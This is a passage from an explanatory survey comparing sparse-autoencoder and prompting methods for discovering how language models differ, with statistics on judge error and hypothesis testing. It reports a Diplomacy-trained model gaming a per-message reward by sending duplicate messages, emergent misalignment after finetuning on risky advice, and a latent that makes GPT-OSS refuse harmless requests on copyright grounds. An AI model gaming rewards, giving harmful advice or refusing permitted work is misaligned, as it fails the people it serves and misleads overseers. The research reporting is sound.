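If the judge makes errors at the same rates for models A and B, subtracting one share from the other gives

$$p_A - p_B = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

Suppose that $q_1$ is 0.8 and $q_0$ is 0.9, and that 40% of A's answers and 20% of B's have the property. The judge reports 38% and 24%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. A researcher who knows the error rates can undo this by solving for $\theta$:

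$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For A, this is (0.38 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7, which is 0.4 again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a sample of texts with trusted labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common something is from imperfect measurements. The error rates will differ between hypotheses, since a judge is better at detecting tables than sarcasm, so a full correction needs labels for each hypothesis. They may also differ between models. If the judge detects a behaviour more readily in one model's writing style, its labels can show a difference where none exists, and a correction that uses the same error rates for both models won't remove it.

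Judging errors can also distort frequency and accuracy. Suppose two models truly differ in 2% of pairs, always in the predicted direction, and the judge picks a model at random in 5% of the remaining pairs. The measured frequency is then 6.9% instead of 2%, and accuracy is about 64% instead of 100%. The frequency difference is still 2 points because the random choices cancel out. This is an advantage of the combined score that Kempf and colleagues criticize. Their separate scores give more information about a finding when the judge is good, but with a careless judge they make a rare, reliable difference look common and unreliable.

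The instructions can make a judge's verdicts more or less cautious. Jiang and colleagues tell their judge to answer no if it is unsure. Kempf and colleagues give theirs four tie-breaking rules to try before it can answer "neither", which probably produces more verdicts on nearly identical answers. Their judge also evaluates up to ten hypotheses at a time to save money, and its verdict on one might influence the next.

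Language models may also give findings higher scores than people do. Zhong and colleagues had a model and human raters estimate how much more often each finding was true of one collection of texts than of the other. For the finding that reviews of a budget airline more often mention a lack of legroom, the model estimated a difference of 38 points and the human raters 16. The model gave the higher estimate for all five findings that the paper discusses in detail. Some of the gap may be due to chance in the original sample, since the model scored the texts that had produced the findings and people scored held-out texts. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the model ranked the findings more accurately than it estimated the size of each difference.

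Human raters are slow and costly. Zhong and colleagues' system produced 3,296 findings, and checking 21 of them cost about $1,500. Raters can also lack the necessary knowledge. The researchers doubt, for example, that an untrained rater can reliably tell whether an account of taking a drug describes a psychedelic.

Even a perfect judge can only decide whether a statement is true, and a true statement may still be a poor explanation. Zhong and colleagues' system found that women mention children or family more often than men do when describing happy moments. The researchers point out that women might mention people of all kinds more often, in which case the finding would be true but misleading.

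### One model as author and judge

Jiang and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues both used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge hypotheses that it had worded itself. A model is likely to interpret a phrase the same way when judging it as when writing it, so it may apply a vague hypothesis such as "is more narrative-driven" more consistently than another model or a person would, which helps both methods.

The acceptance rate probably favours prompting, however. With the prompting method, Gemini judges a summary of differences that it noticed in the same pairs of answers, so it is largely checking its own observations. If Gemini can't detect a subtle change in wording, the prompting method won't report the change, and Gemini may reject it when the SAE does. Both errors make the SAE look worse. A judge from a different developer would help, as would having people check a random sample of verdicts, including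 some rejections.

### Short lists and missed differences

Many comparisons use few hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues found that the frequencies within a list had standard deviations between 24 and 31 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for a list's average frequency is about ±21 points with 10 hypotheses and ±10 with 40. A ten-point difference between two methods could easily be due to chance, even if the judge makes no errors and has read thousands of answers.

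These intervals also assume that the hypotheses are independent, but lists often contain near-duplicates. Zhong and colleagues' system, for example, reported twice, in slightly different words, that reviewers mention rude staff. Repeating the best finding in different words also raises a method's average score. Movva and colleagues avoid this by putting all the hypotheses into one regression and counting only those that help predict the outcome alongside the others. They also divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, because otherwise some hypotheses in a long list will pass by luck.

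None of the scores for open-ended findings measures what a method has missed, a limitation Kempf and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework. A method that reports one obvious, true difference and overlooks a dangerous one can still score perfectly on accuracy and acceptance rate. Planted tests do measure misses, but only of things researchers thought to plant.

The overlap between two methods' findings gives a rough estimate of how many differences both missed. Suppose one method finds 20 true differences, another finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists, so together they have found 35. The second method found half of the first method's differences. If the two work independently, it should have found about half of all the differences, which suggests a total of about 50, with 15 still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The true total is probably higher, because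 both methods tend to find obvious differences and miss subtle ones.

Another approach is to train one classifier to tell the two models' answers apart using only the reported findings, and another using the full text. If the second does much better, the findings have missed some difference, though it may be as minor as punctuation. Dunlap and colleagues' VibeCheck applies this idea by looking for new differences in the pairs its classifier gets wrong. Neither approach can reveal a behaviour that the prompts never brought out.

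### Reading a published comparison

Someone reading a claim that one method beat another can check these points:

- Whether the researchers tested the hypotheses on new answers or on the ones that produced them.
- How many hypotheses each method proposed, how many survived filtering, and how many of those say the same thing.
- Whether the winner changes when frequency and accuracy are reported separately, or when another score is used.
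- Which model judged the findings, whether it also wrote them, and how often people agreed with it.
- For a planted test, how large the planted difference was, whether it appeared in the texts, and what counted as finding it.
- Whether the gap between the methods is larger than the uncertainty that comes from the number of hypotheses.
- Whether the researchers looked for differences that both methods missed.
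- The hypotheses themselves. Reading ten from each list often shows more than the averages do.

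## Finding how models behave differently

Two studies have directly compared SAEs with prompting as ways to find differences in how language models behave. Jiang and colleagues, in a paper released in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concluded that an SAE finds bigger differences. Kempf and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that an improved prompting method does about as well. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the SAE's lead was clearest when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, and Kempf and colleagues only compared models in pairs.

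### Recovering known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tried both methods on texts whose differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from each genre on the website IMDb with 500 from outside it. They also compared chatbot answers rewritten in 13 tones with the originals. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely each method's findings matched the true difference.

| Method | Film genres | Tones |
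|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Prompting (one request to GPT-5) | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Prompting did better on genres and effectively tied with the SAE on tones. GPT-5 can write "romance" if it detects that the films are romances, while the SAE is limited to its existing latents. Its top latent for romance was about "will they/won't they" storylines, which scored half a point, and its top latent for musicals was about developing a creative scenario, which scored nothing. Two SAEs for the much smaller model Gemma 2 2B did notably worse on the same tests, and the one with fewer latents did worst.

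### One model against nine others

Jiang and colleagues then looked for differences that nobody had listed in advance. They collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from ten leading models and searched for what set Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro apart. Each finding's score is the model's lead over its nearest rival in percentage points, as verified by a judge.

Their best-known finding is that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than the other nine models, by about 20 points. In one example, a riddle describes eggs going in and out of a carton and then asks how many "have left the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle never mentions a basket, answered for several possible meanings and asked for more context in case none of them was right. Grok-4 also ended its answers by offering further help far more often than any other model.

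Prompting found the closing offers too. The SAE's version of this finding scored 46.3 points, and the one from the baseline that clusters descriptions scored 46.1. The SAE also produced a separate finding, that Grok-4 asks for details to clarify what the user wants (45.6 points). The clustering baseline's closest finding mixed acknowledging ambiguity with being playful and conversational, and scored 17.8. But the SAE's two top findings overlap, since both descriptions include polite requests for more input, and a phrase like "let me know" could count towards either.

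For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the SAE and the clustering baseline both found heavy use of tables, at 38.1 and 34.6 points respectively. Only the SAE reported corrupted characters (35.4 points), which could also come from a fault in how the researchers saved the answers. The prompting baselines were the only methods to report that the model adds "TL;DR" summaries (almost 17 points) and refuses requests curtly (about 3 points).

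The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the wording of a finding affects its score. The SAE found that the model begins with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!", which scored 50.9 points. The clustering baseline produced the description "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks", which probably refers to the same habit but scored only 13.1. This vaguer description also fits many of the other models' openings, so the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the next closest model is smaller. The other prompting baseline, which summarizes descriptions in batches, missed the openings but found that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses extended analogies (7.6 points), which the SAE missed.

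### Two sets of answers

Jiang and colleagues also made three comparisons that each used only two sets of answers. One compared Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-NeXT, an image-and-text model whose developers finetuned Vicuna to make its language part. The largest difference the SAE found was that LLaVA-NeXT appeals to common knowledge, often by inserting words like "everybody" or "nobody" where they make little sense. In one answer, it refused a request for explicit content in the usual formal way, then added "nobody likes a dirty talker".

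The prompting baselines described LLaVA-NeXT's answers more broadly. The summarizing baseline reported flawed reasoning and misread questions (5.3 points) and factual errors (2.3 points). These descriptions might have scored higher with a different judge. Jiang and colleagues' judge could easily recognise a stray "nobody", but it saw each answer without the user's prompt, so it had no good way to tell whether the model had misread the question.

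In the other two comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2,000 programming problems with and without a short system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. One prompt told the model it was being evaluated, and the other told it that it was deployed in production. With either prompt, the model explained problems more formally and broke them into steps more often. Since both prompts had this effect, it may come from having any system prompt, rather than from being told about an evaluation. The SAE and both prompting baselines found the change.

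The SAE's findings scored higher on average than the baselines'. Its coverage was also better with ten models, but similar or slightly worse with two sets of answers. Part of the lead in average scores comes from differences in list length. Jiang and colleagues publish every hypothesis with a verified difference of more than one point. The table below gives the average difference for the SAE and the clustering baseline, with the number of hypotheses in brackets. The last column includes only as many of the baseline's best hypotheses as the SAE had.

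| Comparison | SAE | Clustering | Clustering, same number as SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine others | 32.9 (4) | 14.7 (5) | 17.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 22.4 (4) | 16.6 (5) | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 26.1 (2) | 13.1 (1) | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna | 5.9 (4) | 3.3 (4) | 3.3 |
| "Deployed" prompt and no prompt | 16.0 (5) | 10.0 (10) | 15.6 |
| "Evaluated" prompt and no prompt | 18.6 (6) | 13.8 (9) | 17.3 |

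With the system prompts, the SAE's lead almost disappears when the lists are equally long. The lead for LLaVA-NeXT depends on one finding, the appeals to common knowledge, without which the SAE's average would fall to 2.6. For Grok-4, though, the SAE stays well ahead.

A high average also doesn't mean the findings are useful. One of the SAE's hypotheses about the "evaluated" prompt, that the model uses "The" to introduce a problem statement, scored 18.8 points. Another, that the model puts punctuation marks at the ends of sentences, phrases or code blocks, scored 15.5. These raise the average as much as a finding about how the model reasons would.

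In a separate case study, Jiang and colleagues used the SAE to track changes across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They kept only latents that became more common with every release. Their judge confirmed that newer models give more nuanced explanations that mention trade-offs, and that models from GPT-4.1 onwards offer follow-up help tailored to the user. They didn't run a prompting baseline on this task, so we don't know whether prompting would have found the same trends.

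### A model trained on risky financial advice

Kempf and colleagues took their 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In one experiment, they compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a version finetuned on risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

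Both methods found the harmful advice. Prompting described it as advice that is "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The judge found a difference of this kind in only 17 of the 500 held-out pairs of answers, and picked the finetuned model in all 17. The SAE's hypothesis described advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against common best practice, often presented as an overly confident solution. The judge found this difference in 86 pairs and picked the finetuned model in 83 of them. The SAE's description fit about five times as many pairs, perhaps because advice can be overconfident without being dangerous.

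The SAE missed the most obvious change. The finetuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens against 495.8 for the original model. Only prompting produced a hypothesis about this, which was correct in 94.2% of the pairs where the judge saw a difference. Prompting also produced the only hypothesis that the finetuned model makes up facts. Only the SAE found certain differences related to finance, such as a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies.

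A difference in length can also distort the SAE's other results. The pipeline counts a latent as present if it is active on even one token, and a long answer gives it more chances. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 500, at random, in both models' answers. The chance that it appears somewhere in an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

This is about 13% for an answer of 68 tokens and 63% for one of 496. The pipeline would record a difference of 50 percentage points, although the latent is equally common in both models' writing. Hundreds of latents could show a gap like this without any of them being about length. A researcher using an SAE should therefore compare average lengths first, which takes one line of code, and perhaps cut the answers to equal lengths before counting.

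### Two versions of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, neither of which had been trained to misbehave. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The preview uses more headings and tables, while the stable version writes in a more continuous, narrative style. A search of the answers confirmed that tables had become more common and that equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, had risen from 5.2% of answers in the stable version to 11.1% in the preview. The SAE identified the increase in equations explicitly, while prompting produced only the vaguer description that the stable version lacked advanced formatting.

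The table gives some of the hypotheses that each method produced, with their accuracy and frequency on the held-out prompts.

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| SAE | Preview uses more pipes and hyphens to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Prompting | Preview uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |
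| SAE | Preview uses more section headers and lists | 78.7% | 72.4% |
| Prompting | Stable prefers continuous narrative | 84.6% | 15.6% |
| SAE | Preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% |

Over the full lists, the SAE's hypotheses about the two Gemini versions had a mean accuracy of 72.3%. Prompting's had a mean accuracy of 63.4%, which isn't far above the 50% expected by chance. Both methods averaged more than 87% on the finetuned models, so the differences between the Gemini versions were harder to identify.

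Prompting produced consistently more abstract hypotheses than the SAE. In Kempf and colleagues' three experiments, prompting's average abstraction scores were between 3.8 and 4.3 out of 5, while the SAE's were between 2.4 and 3.5. The gap was widest, at 4.17 to 2.71, for a model trained to assume that its users are women, although neither method found that assumption. The SAE's scores also varied more, because some of its hypotheses were about behaviour and others were about symbols. The rating models gave both methods low scores for interestingness, with averages between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5, and both hypotheses about tables scored 1.

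### Looking for tokens where the models disagree

Kempf and colleagues tried a third method that uses neither an SAE nor a list of differences written by a language model. They took an answer from one model and had both models predict each of its tokens in turn. They then scored each position $i$ by how strongly the predictions disagreed:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i} + H_{2,i}}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. $H_{1,i}$ and $H_{2,i}$ are the entropies, which measure how spread out each model's probabilities are. The score is therefore highest where the two models give high probability to different tokens.

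If one model gives a heading symbol a probability of 99% and bold type 1%, and the other model does the opposite, the score is about 40. If each model instead spreads 90% of its probability evenly over ten words and the remaining 10% over the ten words the other favours, the score is only about 0.3, even though the models also disagree about the choice of words.

The researchers had each model continue the text 20 times from the highest-scoring positions, then used a language model to look for patterns in the continuations. Most patterns concerned formatting. When a user asked for an anniversary message, the preview always introduced its suggestions with Markdown headings, while the stable version always used bold type. In a mathematics answer, one version put equations between double dollar signs and the other between single ones. A slightly less superficial pattern was that, in an answer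 about a faulty computer mouse, the stable version wrote nearly the same heading in 18 of 20 continuations, while the preview varied its headings.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-by-token methods may inherently struggle to find abstract differences. One reason is how the formula scores tokens. Models are often certain about formatting, so a difference in formatting produces a very high score at a single token. A more cautious tone might change the probabilities slightly at hundreds of tokens without producing a high score at any of them. The method also needs the models' token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The researchers illustrated it with examples but didn't score it alongside the other two methods.

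### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect which method comes out ahead.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared at once | Two or ten | Two |
| Main score | Frequency difference | Frequency and accuracy separately |
| Answers used for scoring | The ones that produced the hypotheses | Answers to 500 new prompts |
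| SAE hypotheses requested | Up to 10 | 40 |
| SAE's reader model sees the user's prompt | No | Yes |
| Judge sees the user's prompt | No | Yes |
| Prompting baseline | Batch summaries, or ten fixed clusters | Clusters of any number, with model names removed |

The number of models compared explains much of the difference between the two results. When Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of answers, the SAE's coverage was no better than prompting's, and a similar share of its hypotheses passed verification. They wrote that language models "remain useful for dataset comparison, especially in simpler two-model settings". Kempf and colleagues' tie fits that finding, but it is little evidence about comparisons among ten models, where the SAE did best. However, the baseline had a harder task there, because Gemini could list only properties that none of the other nine models' answers showed.

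The choice of score matters too, and it may hide some agreement between the studies. Kempf and colleagues found similar frequencies for both methods on the two Gemini versions, but higher accuracy for the SAE. Suppose every hypothesis applied to half of the pairs. The average frequency difference, the score that Jiang and colleagues used, would then be

$$0.5 \times (2 \times 0.634 - 1) \approx 0.13$$

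for prompting, and

$$0.5 \times (2 \times 0.723 - 1) \approx 0.22$$

for the SAE. The real averages could be different, since accurate hypotheses tend to be about rarer behaviours. But with Jiang and colleagues' score, this experiment might well have counted as another win for the SAE. On the other hand, the judge usually rejected more of the SAE's hypotheses before the final test, which may have raised the average accuracy of those that remained.

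The number of hypotheses probably explains some of Jiang and colleagues' result. In their comparisons of system prompts, nearly all of the SAE's lead over clustering came from its shorter list of hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues used a higher limit of 40 hypotheses, which removed most of this advantage.

Access to the users' prompts can't easily explain why the SAE did relatively worse in the later study. Kempf and colleagues gave the SAE's reader model those prompts, which should have helped it. Their judge also saw them, which may have helped the prompting method more, because broad claims about made-up facts or unsuitable advice are hard to check without the user's question. Nobody has measured either effect by running the same comparison with and without the users' prompts.

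We also don't know how much the stronger baseline contributed. Kempf and colleagues changed the clustering, the models, the users' prompts and the scoring all at once, and they didn't report results for the older baselines on their own data. A fairly simple experiment would test this by running the old and new prompting methods on both studies' answers and scoring them all the same way. If the new method closed the gap on Grok-4, the SAE's lead there would have come from a weak baseline; otherwise, the SAE would have a real advantage in comparisons among many models.

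For now, anyone comparing two models has little reason to expect one method to find bigger differences than the other. The two methods will probably find different kinds of difference, since prompting found the short answers and invented facts while the SAE found the mathematical notation. In comparisons of ten models, the published results favour the SAE, but only over baselines that Kempf and colleagues have since improved.

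### Comparisons that use the models' probabilities or activations

Some methods compare more than the models' answers. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. For each word in a large collection of documents, they record an embedding $e_w$, which is a list of 768 numbers that represents the word in its context, and the probability that each model gave the word:

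$$x_w = (e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2})$$

They then train an SAE with 3,000 latents on these lists of 770 numbers. The two probabilities could have too little influence beside the other 768 numbers, so the researchers scale them up until they make up 70% of the list's total magnitude. A latent that responds to both the probabilities and the other numbers picks out words that are used in similar ways and that one model predicts better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the words that activate each latent most strongly, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels by hand.

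Tjuatja and Neubig ran this method on about 80 million words with models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. In both families, the larger model was better at predicting unusual styles, such as old spellings and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the base version at predicting text overall, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.) Yet the chat version was better at predicting 17 of the 26 kinds of text on which the method found a difference, including conversational phrases. The method found the most differences between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size, whose perplexities were almost identical.

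The researchers also checked whether these differences appear when the models write freely. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and quotation marks, and predicted which of two 13-billion-parameter models would produce each one more often. Six predictions held at the 5% significance level, but only three would pass a stricter threshold that accounts for running eight tests. One of the other two strings, "morrow" (from the old spelling "to-morrow"), never appeared in the 500 texts sampled from each model. In a larger set of 5,000 texts, Llama 2 produced it 20 times and OLMo 2 never did.

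*BehaviorBox* has no prompting baseline, and its evaluation relies mostly on the researchers' own reading of the results. A fair baseline would be to show a language model the words, in context, on which the two compared models' probabilities differ most, and ask what those words have in common. Without that test, it is hard to say whether the SAE was necessary, because the probability differences alone might be enough to find the same patterns.

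*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the models' activations. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models from one set of latents. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn latents that serve both models, which is unhelpful for finding differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some latents for each model and share only the rest.

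The researchers compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that one of Qwen's reserved latents controlled how closely it aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Turning this latent down made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. Turning up one of Llama's latents made it produce claims of American superiority. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they were surprised to find a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse requests on copyright grounds. When they turned this latent up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

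Most of the reserved latents, however, didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied somewhat between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by other tests. They compared it with other kinds of crosscoder but not with prompting. A prompting method might also have found the refusals about Tiananmen Square or copyright if the users' prompts included those subjects. A crosscoder also needs relevant text, but it might detect a difference in the activations that doesn't show in the answers.

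### How a model changes during training

One later study does include a prompting baseline. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied which behaviours became more or less common over 25 rounds of training as a language model learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game that involves a lot of negotiation. The model learned by reinforcement learning, which means it played repeatedly and training strengthened whatever earned more reward.

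The SAE pipeline passed the records of 900 games through a reader model, Gemma 3, and looked for latents whose activity rose or fell as training went on. Many of these meant little alone, so a language model grouped those with similar descriptions. For the prompting baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game of about 50,000 tokens, then summarized the summaries from each round. Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

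To test a hypothesis, the researchers showed a judge two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late in training. They asked the judge which came later, first without the hypothesis and then with it. They counted the hypothesis as a success if it made the judge significantly more accurate. Three experts who had helped build the training environment also rated the hypotheses, without knowing which method had produced them.

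| Source of hypotheses | Helped the judge | Helpfulness, rated by experts | Interpretability, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE latents | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single SAE latents | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Prompting | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Groups of latents did better than single latents in both tests. The hypotheses from prompting helped the judge least often, but the experts rated them highest.

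Prompting may have scored low because the excerpts were short. Its hypotheses were about long-term behaviour, such as forming alliances against Germany, and each excerpt was 250 tokens, about half a percent of a game. The SAE's hypotheses were about things that show up in a few sentences, such as the model calling itself Napoleon and using royal titles.

How the researchers chose the excerpts also made the test easier to pass. For an SAE hypothesis, they picked an excerpt where the latent was active from the predicted stage of training, and a random excerpt from the other stage. If the hypothesis was that royal titles become more common, the judge would usually see a late excerpt with titles and an early one without. The hypothesis would help the judge even if titles had been equally common throughout training. So the 90% mainly shows that the behaviours are easy to recognise in a short excerpt.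 The evidence that they became more common comes from the latents' activity across training.

Yan and colleagues repeated the test with 32 people. Their accuracy rose with 7 of the 12 hypotheses from SAE groups and 1 of the 6 from prompting. With so few hypotheses, a gap at least this large in the SAE's favour would appear by chance about one time in eight. Some hypotheses made people less accurate. One from the SAE, about the use of foreign languages, did so because several of the excerpts didn't contain any.

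The SAE did lead the researchers to one unexpected problem. The model earned a small reward for each message it sent during the game's movement phases, and it learned to send duplicates. While looking into this, the researchers noticed that it had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends. Prompting also had successes, such as showing that the model made fewer mistakes with the game's tools as training went on.

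Yan and colleagues also put ten of the SAE's hypotheses into the instructions of an untrained model, as advice on how to play. Its average score was 38.2 over ten games without the advice and 43.7 over ten games with it. They report a p-value of 0.006, but if the spreads they give are standard deviations, the p-value would be about 0.05. They didn't give the model the hypotheses from prompting, so this experiment can't show which method's findings were more useful.

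## Finding what predicts an outcome or occurs together in text

A news site that tests two headlines for each article learns which one drew more clicks, but not why. Explaining the difference is a discovery task like comparing two models, except that each text has an outcome and the researcher wants to know which concepts predict it. In a related task there is no outcome, and the researcher looks for concepts that appear together more often than chance would explain. Both tasks require combining evidence from thousands of texts, and SAEs have some of their best published results on these tasks.

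### How HypotheSAEs works

HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, has three steps. The first is to turn each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and train an SAE on the embeddings. These SAEs are much smaller than typical SAEs trained on language models, because each only has to describe one collection of texts. The one for a set of Wikipedia articles has 32 latents, and the one for speeches in the US Congress has 4,096.

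The second step selects the latents that predict the outcome. It uses lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ holds the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $Z$ holds their latents and $\beta$ holds one coefficient per latent. For yes-or-no outcomes, the first term becomes the loss of a logistic regression. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer nonzero coefficients, so the program adjusts $\lambda$ until the number of latents left equals the number of hypotheses the researcher wants. For pairs of headlines, the program subtracts one headline's latents from the other's and uses the difference to predict which headline won.

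In the third step, GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and describes how the two groups differ. It does this three times. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, applies each description to 200 texts, and the program keeps the description that best matches the latent's activity. The result is a hypothesis such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

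To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each one, and a new regression predicts the outcome from these marks, not the latents' activations. If a predictive latent has a misleading label, its activations therefore can't improve the prediction.

### HypotheSAEs against its rivals

Movva and colleagues built tests with known answers from Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. They marked a text as positive if it belonged to any of the five most common topics (15 in a harder version), and each method had to identify those topics. They also used three real datasets: headline tests from the website Upworthy, Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and congressional speeches with the speaker's party.

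They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods:

- HypoGeniC works by prompting alone. A language model proposes hypotheses from labelled examples, scores them by how well they predict the labels, and writes new ones from the examples they get wrong.
- NLParam mixes prompting with statistics. It trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from embeddings, has a language model label the network's units, and keeps a label only if it improves the predictions.
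- BERTopic groups texts by topic, and a language model only names the groups.

In the table, F1 is the average over the three planted tests. Findings are the hypotheses, out of 20 for each real dataset, that stayed significant on held-out texts. Time and cost are for the congressional speeches, at January 2025 prices.

| Method | F1 | Significant findings (of 60) | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
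| HypotheSAEs | 0.57 | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.51 | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.21 | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.17 | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs improves F1 by at least 0.06, according to the paper's abstract. That smallest gain is over BERTopic, while the gains over the two methods that rely on prompting are 0.36 and 0.40. On the real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced nearly twice as many significant findings as the next best method.

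HypotheSAEs also needs "1-2 orders of magnitude less compute" than recent methods based on language models, according to the abstract. On the speeches, it used about 7 million tokens, compared with 72 million for HypoGeniC and 417 million for NLParam, even though it trained on 114,000 excerpts and the other two used only 20,000. Those two methods have a language model check their hypotheses on every training text, while HypotheSAEs needs one only to label the 20 selected latents and check the labels.

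Movva and colleagues gave the rival methods some advantages, allowing them up to 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs and far more examples than their developers had used. But the comparison was unfair in one way to HypoGeniC, the only pure prompting method. It uses the same model for everything, by default GPT-4o-mini, so it wrote its hypotheses with a weaker model than HypotheSAEs did. HypotheSAEs also had some help on the Wikipedia tests, because the researchers chose which texts to show GPT-4o so that the labels would be about as specific as the planted topics.

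A count of significant findings can also overstate how varied the findings are. At least six of the 15 significant findings about Yelp reviews are versions of bad service or rude staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, near-duplicates can each be significant even if they add only a little to a regression. Significant effects can be very small, too. Speeches that discuss economic growth were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican.

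Still, most of HypotheSAEs' findings seem useful. Three researchers rated the significant findings from headlines and speeches, and by majority vote judged 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 helpful and 29 interpretable. Twenty-three were both, compared with seven for BERTopic, the next best method.

Some findings also went beyond earlier research on the same data. An older study had found that the phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democratic speakers, and HypotheSAEs produced a clearer hypothesis, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". For the headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model predicted the winner with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding HypotheSAEs' 15 raised this to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant alongside the older five. Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random, so the headlines caused the differences in clicks. But it didn't vary one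 concept at a time, so a headline that mentions surprise may win for some other reason.

### How much of the gain comes from the SAE

HypotheSAEs differs from the methods it is compared with in several ways besides the SAE, so Movva and colleagues also tested three versions without an SAE, keeping the labelling the same. In the first, lasso chose 20 of the embedding's 1,536 numbers. In the second, it chose from 256 combinations of those numbers found by PCA. The third replaced the SAE and lasso with a small neural network that had 20 units and was trained to predict the outcome.

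| What GPT-4o labelled | Significant findings (of 60) | Average predictiveness | Label accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Raw embedding numbers | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| PCA combinations | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| Units of a small network | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |

Statistical selection from raw embeddings gives 30 findings, ten more than HypoGeniC, and the SAE adds another 15. The SAE therefore accounts for roughly three fifths of the lead over pure prompting, though some of the ten-finding gap between raw embeddings and HypoGeniC may be due to GPT-4o writing better hypotheses than GPT-4o-mini.

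The SAE makes hardly any difference to prediction. HypoGeniC's hypotheses, averaged in the same way, score about 0.70, close to every row of the table. The SAE does provide units that a short description can fit. A label that applied to every text would have an F1 of 0.67 on this test, so the labels for raw embedding numbers describe them very badly. Half of the hypotheses from raw embedding numbers were still significant, probably because the texts GPT-4o saw did differ in ways related to the outcome, and GPT-4o described some of those differences.

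### Why a fixed list of concepts helps

Most of what makes people click on a headline has too weak an effect to notice by reading. HypotheSAEs' best single hypothesis about headlines has an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than guessing. Suppose that in 10% of headline pairs exactly one headline mentions surprise, and that this headline wins 58% of the time. A language model that reads 20 pairs will see about two such cases, too few to reveal the pattern. The 8,800 training pairs contain 880, and the headline that mentions surprise wins about 510 of them, which would almost never happen by luck because chance alone would give about 440.

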